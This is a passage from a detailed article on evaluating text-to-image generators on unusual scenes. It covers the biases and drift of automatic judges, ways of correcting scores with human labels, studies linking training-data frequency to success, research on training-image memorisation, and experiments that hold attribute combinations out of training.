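- Soft-TIFA, which Kamath and colleagues introduced, asks about each element of the prompt and averages the probabilities of the right answers.

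The type of average affects the score. Suppose a model is 99% sure that a picture shows a bus and 95% sure that it shows a volcano, but gives only a 5% probability that the bus is inside the volcano. The ordinary average is 0.66, which looks decent even though the picture failed the test. The geometric mean, which multiplies the three numbers and takes the cube root, is 0.36.

Kamath and colleagues compared these methods with human judgements of images made from their own prompts, some of which are odd, such as a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo. Given one correct and one incorrect image, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA scored the correct one higher 94.5% of the time, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore and 91.6% for TIFA. But a method can rank images well and still get the success rate wrong. Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image an average of 44.6, while people marked 31.0% of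 its images as correct. For Qwen-Image the figures were 33.8 and 26.8%, so Gemini led by about 11 points on Soft-TIFA and about 4 points in the human judgements.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar company

The best evidence that such software depends on context comes from recognition tests, where the right answer is known. Gairola and colleagues used COCO photographs to compare how well models recognise an object among its most and least typical companions, ranked by NPMI. A skateboard, for example, might appear with a person in one group of photographs and with a cat in the other. Across the modern families of recognition model, which include detectors, CLIP-type models and multimodal language models, the gap in accuracy ranged from 5.4 points for the detector Co-DINO to 11.0 for OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The accuracy measure differs between families, so these figures don't show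 which kind of judge is best.

More training data did not remove the gap. CLIP, trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, had a gap of 9.5 points, while OpenCLIP, trained on about 2 billion, had a gap of 11.0 points. Two models are too few to show that the extra data widened the gap.

Photographs of unlikely combinations may also be harder for other reasons, such as more clutter. To control for this, Gairola and colleagues built STRANGE-Bench, a set of 5,523 generated scenes. Each has one main object and up to five others, which are all typical or all atypical companions for it. Some pairs never appear together in COCO. In the simplest scenes, the main object is alone and only the background varies. The table gives accuracy in typical and atypical scenes.

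| Model | Object alone, background varies | Object with four others |
|---|---|---|
| Co-DINO, trained on COCO | 90.8 and 87.9 | 85.5 and 77.3 |
| Grounding DINO, no extra training | 94.9 and 95.0 | 90.9 and 87.2 |
| DINOv3, fine-tuned on COCO | 91.3 and 92.0 | 88.6 and 48.0 |

Changing only the background to an atypical one had little effect on these three models, but atypical accompanying objects had a large effect on one of them. This is mildly encouraging for tests with unusual settings, since a bus alone in a crater is closer to the case where only the background is atypical. But another version of DINOv3, in which only the final layer was trained on the task, lost 10.8 points from the background alone. The scenes were also deliberately simple, with every object fully visible, and a bus half hidden by volcanic steam would be harder to recognise.

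The researchers' filtering may have made the gaps look smaller than they are. A scene entered the benchmark only if another program, SAM3, found every requested object in it. This removed the generator's mistakes, but it also removed any correct pictures in which SAM3 missed an object. Those are the pictures that other software is most likely to get wrong too.

A human check rules out the explanation that the generator drew the strange scenes badly. On an early version of the benchmark, people listed everything they could identify in 100 scenes with a single object and 100 with objects that never appear together in COCO. They named the main object in 98.3% of the first group and 97.3% of the second, while the fine-tuned DINOv3's score fell from 98.0% to 67.0%.

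Qu and Xie tested CLIP more directly against the frequencies in its training data. In their 200,000 generated pairings, CLIP had to name one of the two objects. Its accuracy was 14 points lower for the 5% of pairs with the lowest PMI than for the 5% with the highest. The gap was only slightly smaller for a larger version of CLIP, at 13.4 points compared with 14.8 for the smallest.

Some of those 14 points may be due to the generator, as Qu and Xie acknowledge. They made the pictures with FLUX.1-dev, which may have drawn rare pairs less well and so given CLIP worse pictures to recognise. Their second experiment mostly avoids this problem by using real photographs of the main object, with a small picture of another object pasted over at most a tenth of the image. CLIP's accuracy still differed by 10 points between the pairs with the highest and lowest PMI.

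The bias carried over to LLaVA, a vision-language model built on CLIP. On questions whose correct answer was "yes", LLaVA was more likely to answer correctly if the things mentioned often appear together in captions. Like the judge in the opening example, a judge with this bias would reject correct pictures of unusual scenes. Qu and Xie suggest that LLaVA answers "yes" to familiar pairs regardless of what the image shows, but this result covers only questions whose correct answer was "yes".

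CLIP's bias may also affect what generators learn. The LAION-400M dataset excludes image-caption pairs that CLIP scored as poorly matched. If CLIP underrates correct captions of strange scenes, this filter will have removed some of the few examples of such scenes.

Retraining the judge on strange pictures helps, but the improvement carries over poorly to other sets of images. Gairola and colleagues retrained DINOv3 on photographs with out-of-place objects pasted in, plus some generated scenes. Its average gap fell from 22.2 points to −0.8 on STRANGE-Bench, but only from 5.5 to 3.9 on COCO photographs, and it hardly changed on photographs from another collection, Objects365. Qu and Xie found that training on edited photographs cut CLIP's gap on other edited photographs from 10 points to 1 but made almost no difference on their fully generated images. A tester therefore can't assume that a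 judge retrained on one kind of strange image will be reliable on another.

### People are affected too

Older software had these problems too. In *The Elephant in the Room*, Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018) pasted an elephant into a photograph of a living room and moved it around. The detector often missed the elephant and once labelled it a chair. Sometimes it also stopped detecting a cup or a book elsewhere in the room, so a strange object can affect whether software detects other objects in the picture. The cut-out's sharp edges may have contributed to the errors, since natural photographs don't have them. Rosenfeld and colleagues noted that people recognise objects out of context but need more time.

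In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested how well people recognise objects in strange scenes seen only briefly. They used software to render household scenes in which an object floated in the air, appeared in the wrong place or was two to four times its normal size. Volunteers saw each image for a fifth of a second and typed a word for the marked object. All three changes reduced their accuracy, including enlarging the object, although larger objects are normally easier to recognise.

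The paper also reports how well people recognised objects pasted into photographs. They recognised the largest objects 70.7% of the time in a scene where the objects belonged and 59.0% of the time in one where they didn't. For the smallest objects, accuracy was 18.8% and 5.9%. In the original photographs, it was 88.7% for large objects and 56.0% for small ones, so pasting alone lowered accuracy a lot.

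These results and the one-point drop among Gairola and colleagues' raters suggest that people judge strange scenes well if they look carefully. Raters who rush through hundreds of thumbnails may not judge them well, so testers should show images at full size and avoid pay schemes that reward speed.

### Judges go out of date

GenEval's automatic scores were close to human ones when it appeared in 2023. To check whether this was still true, Kamath and colleagues had people score the images that eight generators produced for GenEval's 553 prompts. The table shows the percentage of images that passed for seven of the generators, ordered roughly from oldest to newest.

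| Generator | GenEval's software | People |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| SDXL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| BAGEL, with reasoning | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The software underestimated Gemini by 17.7 points and ranked it behind Qwen-Image and BAGEL, while people ranked it first. When a language model rewrote the prompts, people passed at least 94.8% of the images from each of the last four generators in the table, which left almost no room for the benchmark to show further improvement.

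One of the errors involves an ordinary prompt, "a dining table". COCO photographs usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. BAGEL drew a good table that didn't look like that, and the detector reported a bench and no table. Whether an image is strange therefore depends on the judge's training set as well as the generator's, and the two can be quite different.

A small difference in total scores can also hide many errors. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the software's total was only about two points from the human raters'. But when GenEval was new, its software agreed with people on only 83% of individual images in a set that included some from this model. It wrongly passed about as many images as it wrongly rejected. If the balance between these two errors differs between ordinary and unusual scenes, the software's total can be too high for one kind of scene and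 too low for the other.

Vision-language models also become less reliable judges as newer image generators appear. Kamath and colleagues used three versions of Qwen's vision-language model, from August 2024, January 2025 and September 2025, as the judge for VQAScore. Each version's scores matched human judgements well for images from generators older than that version, but less well for images from newer ones. Soft-TIFA, which uses separate questions, stayed more reliable, but Kamath and colleagues warn that it may also drift over time. They advise against closed judges such as GPT-4o because a company can change or withdraw them. Huberman and colleagues used GPT-4o to score FLUX on contradictory prompts, so researchers may be unable to repeat that scoring exactly in a few years.

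### How well the judges agree with people about altered worlds

Lei and colleagues compared the software that scores images for CF-World, their benchmark of scenes with altered laws of nature, with two human raters. The raters scored 1,000 images, half from Nano Banana Pro and half from FLUX.2-dev, without knowing which model had made each image or how the software had scored it. The researchers sorted all scores into five bands and calculated a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. The kappa between the two raters was 0.85.

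| Prompt | Gemini-3-Pro and people | Qwen3-VL and people |
|---|---|---|
| Real law | 0.705 | 0.766 |
| Altered law, result stated | 0.577 | 0.696 |
| Altered law, result not stated | 0.698 | 0.697 |

Agreement was lower for altered laws in all four cases, but Gemini's figure of 0.698 was almost the same as its figure for real laws, even though those prompts left the model to work out the result. Kappa also depends on how widely the scores vary, so it can fall when most images are about equally bad, even if the judge is no worse. And it doesn't show whether a judge is too strict or too lenient, which a tester needs to know to correct a score.

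Gemini's agreement with people differed more between generators. It was 0.835 for images from Nano Banana Pro, which is also a Gemini model, and 0.584 for images from FLUX.2-dev. Qwen's agreement was about the same for both. Gemini may be better at interpreting images from a related model, or Nano Banana Pro's successes and failures may be easier to tell apart. Either way, a judge that is reliable for one generator's images may not be reliable for another's.

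A vision-language model may answer from familiar facts rather than from what the image shows. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) tested this with images edited to contradict a familiar fact, and found that accuracy fell most from the unedited originals on counting questions. The main test also stated the familiar fact to the models, which may have increased the drop. A model used to score generated images could make the same error, reporting eight legs on a spider correctly drawn with seven and failing the image.

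The opposite error, a false positive, also occurs. Qwen3-VL at first gave high marks to ordinary-looking images, so Lei and colleagues told it to look for flaws. The stricter instruction may reduce false positives but lead the model to reject more correct images, and kappa doesn't measure how far one error replaced the other.

### Correcting the score

Both errors fit into one formula. If g is the generator's true success rate, h is the share of correct images that the judge passes, and f is the share of incorrect images that it passes, then:

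score = g · h + (1 − g) · f

Solving for the true rate gives:

g = (score − f) / (h − f)

In the opening example f is zero, so the corrected rate is 0.765 / 0.85 = 90% for the volcano and 0.855 / 0.95 = 90% for the road, which leaves no gap between them.

False positives have the opposite effect. Suppose the generator's true success rate falls from 90% on the road to 60% in the volcano. The judge recognises every correct image and rejects every failed road image, but it passes half of the failed volcano images because it only checks for the two objects, and those images show a bus in front of the volcano rather than in it. The volcano's measured score is 60% plus half of the remaining 40%, or 80%, so the drop appears to be 10 points instead of 30.

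To find out which error is larger, people have to check some of the images. A practical way is to sample separately from the images the judge passed and those it rejected. In the opening example, the judge would pass about 765 of 1,000 volcano images and reject 235. Of the rejected ones, 135 would actually be correct. If people looked at 100 from each group, they would find that all 100 passes were right and that about 57 of the rejected images were right as well. The estimate is then:

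0.765 × 1.00 + 0.235 × 0.57 = 0.90

Applying the same procedure to the road images would show that about 31 in 100 rejected images were correct, and would again give an estimate of 90%.

The result still has sampling error. For the volcano, the 100 rejected images contribute a margin of about 2.3 points. Finding no errors among 100 passes is also compatible with an error rate of up to 3.7%, which could lower the result by nearly 3 points. If people had scored 200 random images without software, the margin would have been about 4 points, so the judge saves less work than a tester might hope. It saves more when it is more accurate or when the tester can get only a few human labels for a very large set of images.

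The tester needs a separate sample for each setting because the judge's errors differ between them. A single check on a mixture of road and volcano images would produce one average correction, too large for the road and too small for the volcano. The sample also has to come from the generator under test. People who build collections of strange images have also concluded that software alone is not enough. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) describes a set of 18,000 generated counterintuitive images with captions. Many of the pairs did not fully match, and five experts reviewed them.

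This matters for the most relevant benchmark result so far, the average drop of 12 points that Lei and colleagues found when open models drew rare pairs instead of common ones. Qwen3-VL scored those images, but its scores were compared with human ratings only on scenes with real and altered laws, not on the rare pairs. A judge with the ten-point weakness in the example would alone produce most of that drop. Qwen3-VL is much newer than CLIP or the version of LLaVA that Qu and Xie tested, and its bias may well be smaller. A few hundred human labels on the rare and common pairs would settle how large that bias is.

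### What counts as correct when nobody has seen the scene

A correction based on human labels assumes that people know the right answer. They can tell whether an image shows a bus and a volcano, but whether the bus is inside the volcano is less clear if it is parked on the rim. Raters also have to judge things they may never have seen.

Lighting in unusual scenes can be hard to score. A bus beside a lava lake should have an orange glow on its lower panels, but the strength of the glow depends on the distance, the time of day and the camera's exposure. On the Moon, dust from a van's wheels should fall straight back to the ground because there is no air to hold it up. Many raters would still accept a cloud of dust behind the van because it looks like the off-road advertisements they have seen. Some might also reject a black sky without stars, although that is what the Apollo photographs show.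 People have their own expectations about how scenes should look, so they will tend to miss errors when a generator has learned the same expectations from films.

Scale is also hard to judge, because volcanic craters range from a few metres to many kilometres wide, so a bus that takes up half of one isn't necessarily wrong. The rater has to use other clues, such as the size of the rocks or the texture of the ground. Contact with the ground is easier to judge, since tyres should touch the surface and cast a shadow where they do, but people may overlook a slight gap in an otherwise impressive picture. In experiments by Bomatter and colleagues, objects were harder to name when they were the wrong size or floating, so a judge might report a missing bus when the actual fault is that the bus is floating.

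Scoring an image's content and physical plausibility separately is better than asking whether the image is correct. For a prompt asking for a bus inside a volcano, one score could cover whether the bus and volcano are present and whether the bus is inside the volcano. A second could cover light, scale, dust and contact with the ground. The tester should write the rules before seeing any images, including whether a bus on the rim passes and whether the scene needs lava. Two raters should answer each question independently. If they agree about the bus but not about the light, the first score is usable and the second needs better rules, or raters who know about volcanoes.

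The second score also needs an ordinary scene for comparison, since generators make mistakes with shadows on city streets too.

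## What the training data of open models reveal

A picture of a bus in a volcano may score well because the model was trained on pictures of the same scene, and checking this requires looking in the training data. This is possible for the older Stable Diffusion models, which were trained on LAION. Researchers have counted how often a combination occurs in LAION and checked whether the count predicts how well a model draws it. They have also searched LAION for the images closest to generated pictures.

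### Counting who does what to whom

A common explanation for why models fail to draw a horse riding an astronaut is that they were trained on so many pictures of people riding horses. Lovering and Pavlick (2023), in *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 2.1, which newer open models have long surpassed.

Lovering and Pavlick used software to search about 1.37 billion LAION captions for a subject, a verb and an object, such as a dog chasing a ball. It found all three in only about 10% of the captions, as many captions are fragments without a verb. The researchers then chose relations with a wide range of counts, dropped any that nobody could draw, and added reversed versions, such as a ball chasing a dog, for a total of 769 prompts. The model made one image for each prompt. Five people rated how well each image matched its prompt, from "strongly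 disagree" to "strongly agree", and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1.

They analysed the ratings with an equation of this form:

rating = a + b₁ · log₁₀(requested + 1) + b₂ · log₁₀(reverse + 1) + terms for the single words

Here "requested" is the number of captions with the relation in the prompt, and "reverse" is the number with the roles swapped. Because the counts are on a log scale, b₁ and b₂ are roughly the change in rating that goes with a tenfold rise in the corresponding count. The other terms adjust for how often each word appears in other captions, much as PMI does by dividing.

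| Relations in the training captions | Average rating | Requested relation ten times as common | Reverse relation ten times as common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the requested one occurs | 0.56 | +0.31 | not applicable |
| Only the reverse occurs | 0.44 | not applicable | −0.06 (p = 0.38) |
| Both occur, prompt asks for the more common | 0.50 | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both occur, prompt asks for the rarer | 0.46 | +0.14 | −0.11 (p = 0.11) |

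Among prompts whose reverse relation never occurred, ratings were 0.31 higher, almost a third of the scale, with each tenfold increase in the frequency of the requested relation. In this group, 26 prompts had a relation that occurred more than 100 times, and 18 of them had an average rating above 0.75, which Lovering and Pavlick counted as a success. But the correlation between frequency and rating was only 0.42, so frequency accounted for less than a fifth of the variation. The model also drew some relations well even though they had occurred ten times or fewer. Lovering and Pavlick suggest that training on common relations may help the model draw similar rare ones. For example, pictures of dogs biting bones might help it draw a hound chewing a stick.

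The model rarely drew relations well if they never occurred in the captions. At least half of the individual ratings for these relations were 0.25 or lower, meaning the rater disagreed that the image matched. But at least a quarter were 0.75 or higher, so the model was not entirely limited to relations in the captions.

The results offer little support for the usual explanation of the horse and the astronaut. If a common reverse relation were the problem, unseen relations should have scored lower the more common their reverse was. The estimated effect was −0.06 (p = 0.38), which implies a 95% interval from about −0.19 to +0.07, so some harm remains possible. The paper's abstract uses the horse and the astronaut to illustrate the harm, although according to its discussion section there is no strong evidence for it. The harm was clear only when both directions of a relation occurred in the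 training data and the prompt asked for the more common one.

For unseen relations, the usual roles of single words seem to matter more. The rating fell by 0.19 for each tenfold rise in how often other captions used the prompt's subject as an object. A ball chasing a dog may therefore be hard to draw because captions usually describe things being done to balls, rather than because many describe dogs chasing balls. A bus inside a volcano could be hard to draw for a similar reason if volcanoes nearly always appear in the training data as backdrops and rarely with objects inside them.

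Failures for rare and common relations also seemed to differ. Lovering and Pavlick show six failures for relations that occurred at most three times, and five of them contain only the subject or only the object. Of their six failures for common relations, all contain the subject and four also contain the object, but only two show the right relation between them. Six examples of each are too few to establish a pattern, but the missing objects resemble the castle without a coaster.

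The counts are rough. In a sample of 100 captions in which the software had found a relation, 36 did not contain one. "Unseen" means only that the software found no example. Lovering and Pavlick checked four unseen relations, including a man hitting a kid, by searching for captions with all three words, and found no real examples among the ones they read. The method can't count scenes like "a bus in a volcano", which matter most here, because the phrase has no verb. Its results are evidence about rare actions and reversed roles, and may not carry over to unusual settings.

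### Why counts of single things are not enough

A larger study counted single concepts. Udandarao and colleagues compared the frequency of nouns in LAION-Aesthetics, a part of LAION with more attractive images, with the scores of 24 generators on prompts from eight collections. The scores rose in a straight line as frequency rose exponentially:

score = a + b · log₁₀(number of training examples)

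If going from 1,000 to 10,000 pictures of volcanoes raised a model's score by five points, the next five points would take another 90,000 pictures, and the five after that another 900,000.

The evidence for this rule is weaker for generators than for recognition models. The main score for generators came from software that rates how attractive an image is, which is a poor measure of whether the image shows the requested concept. CLIP scores, which compare the image with the prompt, followed a similar trend. But the same study found that CLIP recognises common concepts better than rare ones, so some of that trend could come from CLIP rather than the generators.

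Existing human ratings gave inconsistent results, so Udandarao and colleagues ran a small test. They used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate portraits of 360 people whose names appeared in the training captions with very different frequencies. Six volunteers compared the portraits with reference photographs, and the match again improved in line with the logarithm of the frequency. But faces are a special case, because a model can't produce a particular person's likeness by combining other things it has learned, whereas it might be able to produce a bus in a volcano that way.

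Udandarao and colleagues acknowledge that they studied concepts only in isolation, so their rule is compatible with two very different kinds of model. Suppose one model draws a bus correctly 95% of the time and a volcano 90% of the time, and can combine them freely. If its errors are independent, it will get both right in about 86% of images, however rarely the two appeared together in training. A second model draws each one alone just as well as the first, but can combine them only if it has seen them together. A test of single concepts would give the same results for both models, however often each concept appeared in training.

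Two studies of CLIP have looked at pairs, and they point in different directions. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* tested captions and photographs whose combination of objects never occurred in a model's training data. When CLIP had to find the right photograph for a caption, it did about as well on these as on combinations it had seen. Its success depended on the geometric mean of the single frequencies, which for two objects is the square root of their product:

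average frequency = √( number with a bus × number with a volcano )

By this formula, doubling the number of volcano pictures helps as much as doubling the number of bus pictures, and it takes far fewer new pictures because volcanoes are rarer. Yet Qu and Xie found that CLIP's accuracy did depend on how often two things appeared together.

The difference may come from the choice of pairs. The first study used ordinary photographs from two standard collections, so many of its unseen pairs were probably ordinary things that happened not to appear together in one dataset. It also counted a search as successful if the right photograph was among the first ten results, which CLIP could sometimes achieve by recognising only one of the objects. Neither study tested a generator, which has to fit the bus into the crater as well as recognise it.

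### Searching for whole copies

Counts show what a model could have copied, and researchers compare its output with the training images to find out whether it did. Nasr and colleagues looked for whole copies in Stable Diffusion's output. To make copying as likely as they could, they prompted the model with the captions of the 350,000 training images that had the most near-duplicates. They generated 500 images for each caption, or 175 million in total. Different starting noise normally produces different pictures, so if at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a copy and compared the result with the training images.

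For this comparison, they measured how far apart two images a and b are as

distance = √( Σ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d )

where aᵢ and bᵢ are the colour values at the same point in the two images, and d is the number of values. The distance runs from 0 for identical images to 1. Saving an image as a medium-quality JPEG file changes it by about 0.02, and the researchers counted anything up to 0.15 as a copy. By this rule they found 94 copied training images, or 109 when they also included near-copies that they recognised by eye.

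That is about one in 3,200 of the captions, even though the researchers had chosen the captions most likely to produce copies. The rate for prompts in general should be much lower. Duplication was a major factor, since most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. But it wasn't sufficient, because nearly all of the 350,000 most-duplicated images were never copied.

Duplication isn't strictly necessary for a model to reproduce a training image. Google's Imagen reproduced three of the 500 most atypical images in its training data, and each of the three occurred only once. Stable Diffusion reproduced none of its 10,000 most atypical images. Imagen also copied 23 of its 1,000 most-duplicated images. Nasr and colleagues call this a much higher rate than Stable Diffusion's, but the Stable Diffusion test went much further down the list of most-duplicated images, to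 those with fewer duplicates, so the comparison exaggerates the difference.

A generated image can be close to a training image without being a copy. The researchers also generated about a million images with small models trained on CIFAR-10, a public collection of tiny pictures. With a strict cut-off of 0.05, nearly all the apparent copies were just blue skies or green landscapes. One generated sky was only 0.06 from its nearest training image, but about as close to many other skies. Another picture, which was a real copy, was 0.07 from its nearest training image but more than 0.2 from almost all the others. The researchers therefore compared each image's distance to its nearest training image with its distances to the 50 closest. This method found 1,280 different copied images, or 2.5% of the training set. Counted once each, these copies made up about 0.12% of the output.

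These results are fairly reassuring for tests with unusual scenes. Models copy a whole training image mainly when the prompt is that image's caption, as *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) also describes, and usually when the image has many duplicates in the training data. "A bus inside a volcano" is unlikely to meet either condition, but a prompt describing a famous generated picture might. For example, newer web collections may contain hundreds of copies of OpenAI's astronaut on a horse, with captions that match the prompt.

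### Searching for copied parts

It is harder to rule out that the model copied the bus from one photograph and the crater from another, because the extraction method would miss this. To decide whether two generated images were nearly identical, Nasr and colleagues divided each into 16 tiles and judged their similarity by the pair of tiles that differed most. If the same copied bus appeared in front of a different crater each time, the method would count the images as different because of the craters.

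Programs that search for the nearest training image have a related problem. They usually turn each whole image into a list of numbers and compare the lists. Somepalli and colleagues point out that a collage of two photographs can't be very close to both of them if the photographs are far from each other, because of the triangle inequality:

distance(A, B) ≤ distance(A, collage) + distance(collage, B)

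If the bus photograph A and the crater photograph B are 0.9 apart, the collage can't be within 0.2 of both. So Somepalli and colleagues divided the lists into sections, compared each section with its counterpart, and kept the best match. A copied bus can then match even if the rest of the image is different.

They also tested how well various programs find the source of a copied part. In one test, a diffusion model replaced half of each photograph. In another, they cut an object or a background out of a photograph, altered it and pasted it into a different one. Scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means the program always ranked the true sources highest.

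| Search program | Half of a photograph kept | Altered object or background pasted elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| SSCD, built to detect copies | 99.9 | 67.0 |
| DINO, comparing sections | 98.9 | 46.4 |
| CLIP | 47.5 | 20.4 |

The second test is much more like looking for a bus that was copied into a crater, and even the best program often failed to rank the source highly. Finding no match for an unusual scene is therefore fairly good evidence that the scene wasn't copied whole, but much weaker evidence that it isn't a collage of copied parts.

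Somepalli and colleagues searched for the sources of Stable Diffusion's images in only 12 million of the more than 2 billion images it was trained on, so they probably missed many copies. They also found that models trained on 300 or 3,000 portraits copied whole pictures, while one trained on the full set of portraits produced pictures that were only very similar to training images. A model trained on ImageNet showed no detectable copying. But Stable Diffusion did copy, despite its much larger training set, so training on more images doesn't guarantee that a model won't copy.

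Some copies of training images are mostly intact but vary in one part. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, calls these "template verbatims". To identify one, a researcher has to find the original and mask the part that varies. Webster found that newer systems produced them even when their makers had removed duplicates from the training data. This may be because the removal can miss near-duplicates that differ in one part.

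More recent work has looked for causes of copying other than duplication. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) mentions studies of how training proceeds and of particular groups of parameters. It identifies whose model it is testing by using the model's tendency to produce near-identical images for certain prompts. *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings* (2026) points to the numbers that represent the prompt. If that is right, rewording a prompt could affect whether the model copies, which would be another reason to test several versions.

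### A teapot on a mountain

ImageNet has about 1.2 million images, few enough to search completely. *Compositional Discrete Latent Code for High Fidelity, Productive Diffusion Models* tested whether its generated pictures of teapots on mountains were new by using the recognition model DINOv2 to find the five closest training images. None of them showed a teapot on a mountain.

Only part of the system, however, learned from ImageNet alone. A language model translates the prompt into a code, and a diffusion model draws an image from that code. The diffusion model was trained on ImageNet, but the language model learned to write the codes from 9 million captioned LAION images, which the search did not cover. Some of those images might have shown teapots on mountains, and the language model could have learned a suitable code from them. The diffusion model would still have had to draw a scene that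 was new to it, so the result is good evidence that the diffusion model recombined what it had learned, but weaker evidence that the system as a whole did.

The search could also have missed relevant images, because it started from the generated pictures and looked for training images that resembled them overall. If an ImageNet photograph showed a tiny teapot on a large mountain, DINOv2 might have placed it among the mountain landscapes, far from a picture dominated by a teapot. Another example in the same paper shows how easily a claim of absence can be wrong. The main text states that ImageNet contains no paintings of flowers, but according to an appendix it contains some, though none of the particular flower in the model's painting.

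A more direct check would be to look through every image labelled as a teapot. Teapots are one of ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which have about 1,200 images each, so a person could inspect the whole category in an afternoon. Tagging software could then search for teapots in the backgrounds of other pictures.

### A generator trained only on ImageNet

Degeorge, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Can We Go With ImageNet for Text-to-Image Generation?*, trained their generators only on ImageNet's pictures. Their best model scored 0.67 on GenEval, a test of simple object arrangements, the same score they list for FLUX-dev. It did slightly better than FLUX-dev on prompts with two objects (0.82 compared with 0.81) but much worse on counting (0.47 compared with 0.79). The researchers also show generated images of a penguin painting at an easel and a tortoise with a giraffe's head and neck.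 So a generator doesn't need billions of pictures to combine things in ways that are probably absent from its training photographs.

Captions made the largest difference. ImageNet has category names but no descriptions, so the simplest captions were "an image of" plus the category. One of the models scored 0.11 on GenEval when trained on these, and 0.55 when trained on detailed machine-written captions for the same pictures. The short captions leave out the grass around a golden retriever, so a model can learn that grass is part of what "golden retriever" means. A caption that names both lets it learn them separately. The same could apply to buses and roads, since people seldom mention the road when they caption a picture of a bus.

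For some of the training, the researchers also pasted a smaller picture from a different category onto each image and captioned the result, which affects which combinations count as new. This raised one model's GenEval score from 0.51 to 0.61, with large gains on two-object prompts and on giving each object the right colour. It did not help a model that worked directly with pixels.

These collages put many unusual pairs into the training data. ImageNet's categories form 499,500 possible pairs. If each of the 1.2 million images had one randomly chosen partner, about 91% of those pairs would appear at least once, a far higher share than in the original photographs. A penguin next to a teapot would then no longer be a new combination, but the model would still have to place them in a single believable scene, which a pasted rectangle doesn't show.

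Degeorge and colleagues trained their generators only on ImageNet pictures, but the complete systems also relied on other data. An existing language model processed the prompts, and most of the generators produced images in a compressed format taken from Stable Diffusion.

### Models that nobody outside can search

The strongest commercial generators can't be studied in this way because their makers keep the training data private. Nasr and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google, could test Imagen but couldn't show the training images it had copied. Even a model that anyone can download may have secret training data. Degeorge and colleagues couldn't even give the number of training images for FLUX-dev. Open collections also shrink as images disappear from the web. Degeorge and colleagues mention a newer alternative, MONET, an openly licensed set of 105 million captioned images released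 in 2026.

A tester without the training data can still generate many images from one prompt and check whether they are nearly identical. If forty images of a bus in a volcano differ in angle, crater and light, the model is probably not copying one whole photograph. The test can't rule out copied parts, and very similar images might come from a strong learned default rather than from copying. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods relied on extra information such as captions or access to the training set, which outsiders usually don't have for a commercial model.

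### Frequency and its companions

Even with complete access to the training data, a link between frequency and success doesn't show that frequency is the cause. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge that they assumed it was, and that whatever makes a relation common may also affect success in other ways. For example, dogs chase balls in open spaces, in full view of the camera, which may make the scene easier to learn from each picture. Raters may also recognise it more easily. The phrase was probably also more common in the text encoder's training data, which Lovering and Pavlick did not search. Their equation accounts for the frequency of single words but not for any of these differences.

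Udandarao and colleagues ruled out the possibility that recognition models do better on common concepts simply because the training data contain more near-copies of the test pictures. They used a model trained on a set of 200 million images without the 50 million that most resembled the test pictures. Its accuracy was much lower overall, but it still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. They did not repeat this with a generator. Testing whether a missing combination causes a generator to fail would require removing the combination from a training set that contains it, keeping plenty of examples of each part, and training the model again.

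## Experiments that hold combinations out of training

Retraining a large generator to test the effect of leaving out one combination would be very expensive, but several groups have run the experiment cheaply with small models and simple pictures. Because they choose every training image, they know for certain which combinations are new to the model.

### How the experiment works

Researchers choose two attributes, such as shape and colour, and arrange all possible pairings in a grid. They train a model on some of the combinations and then ask it to generate the held-out ones.

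| | Red | Blue | Purple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | trained | trained | held out |
| Square | trained | held out | trained |
| Triangle | held out | trained | trained |

This grid has a coverage of 67%, because six of the nine combinations are in the training set. Every shape and every colour still appears in two of those six. If purple appeared in none of them, a failure on the purple circle might only mean that the model had never learned purple. The training set contains no purple circles, so the model can't succeed by copying one.

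In an early version of the test, *Benchmark for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2021), Park, Azadi and colleagues used captioned photographs of birds and flowers and withheld about a tenth of the common adjective-noun pairs, such as "blue beak", from training. Captions with withheld pairs might also be longer or more complicated than others, which could itself cause failures, so they also took captions with familiar pairs and changed only the adjective, for example from "red beak" to "blue beak".

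An image passed if CLIP could pick out its caption from 100 candidates. For the best of the three generators, all of an older type than diffusion models, the pass rate was 53.5% with familiar colour pairs, 50.7% with captions that naturally contained a withheld pair, and 42.1% with the swapped captions. Testing only the natural captions would have shown a loss of about 3 points instead of 11. For shape words such as "long", natural and swapped captions with withheld pairs scored about the same. FID barely differed between the familiar colour captions (14.4) and the swapped ones (14.3), despite the drop in pass rate.

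CLIP may have caused part of the drop, since it recognises unusual pairs less well. Park and colleagues also identified the withheld pairs from captions, so a photograph of a blue beak could have stayed in the training set if its caption didn't mention the blue beak. Drawing the training images with software avoids both problems.

### The Visual Generative Lab

Sethi and colleagues held combinations of attributes out of training in the Visual Generative Lab, released in November 2026. Their software draws simple shapes on a 64-by-64-pixel canvas and varies six attributes: size, position, rotation, count, shape and colour. They trained diffusion models with about 22 million parameters from scratch on these pictures. The models received each attribute directly as a number or label, so a text encoder could not introduce errors.

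Fixed rules, rather than a judge, determine whether an image passes. For example, an object has to be within 2 pixels of the requested position, and its colour has to be closer to the requested colour than to any other in the palette. When Sethi and colleagues applied the rules to perfectly drawn images, every image passed.

The table shows how often the models got an attribute right in held-out combinations, averaged over six training runs. They were right at least 99% of the time on combinations they had seen in training.

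| Attributes combined | Attribute scored | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
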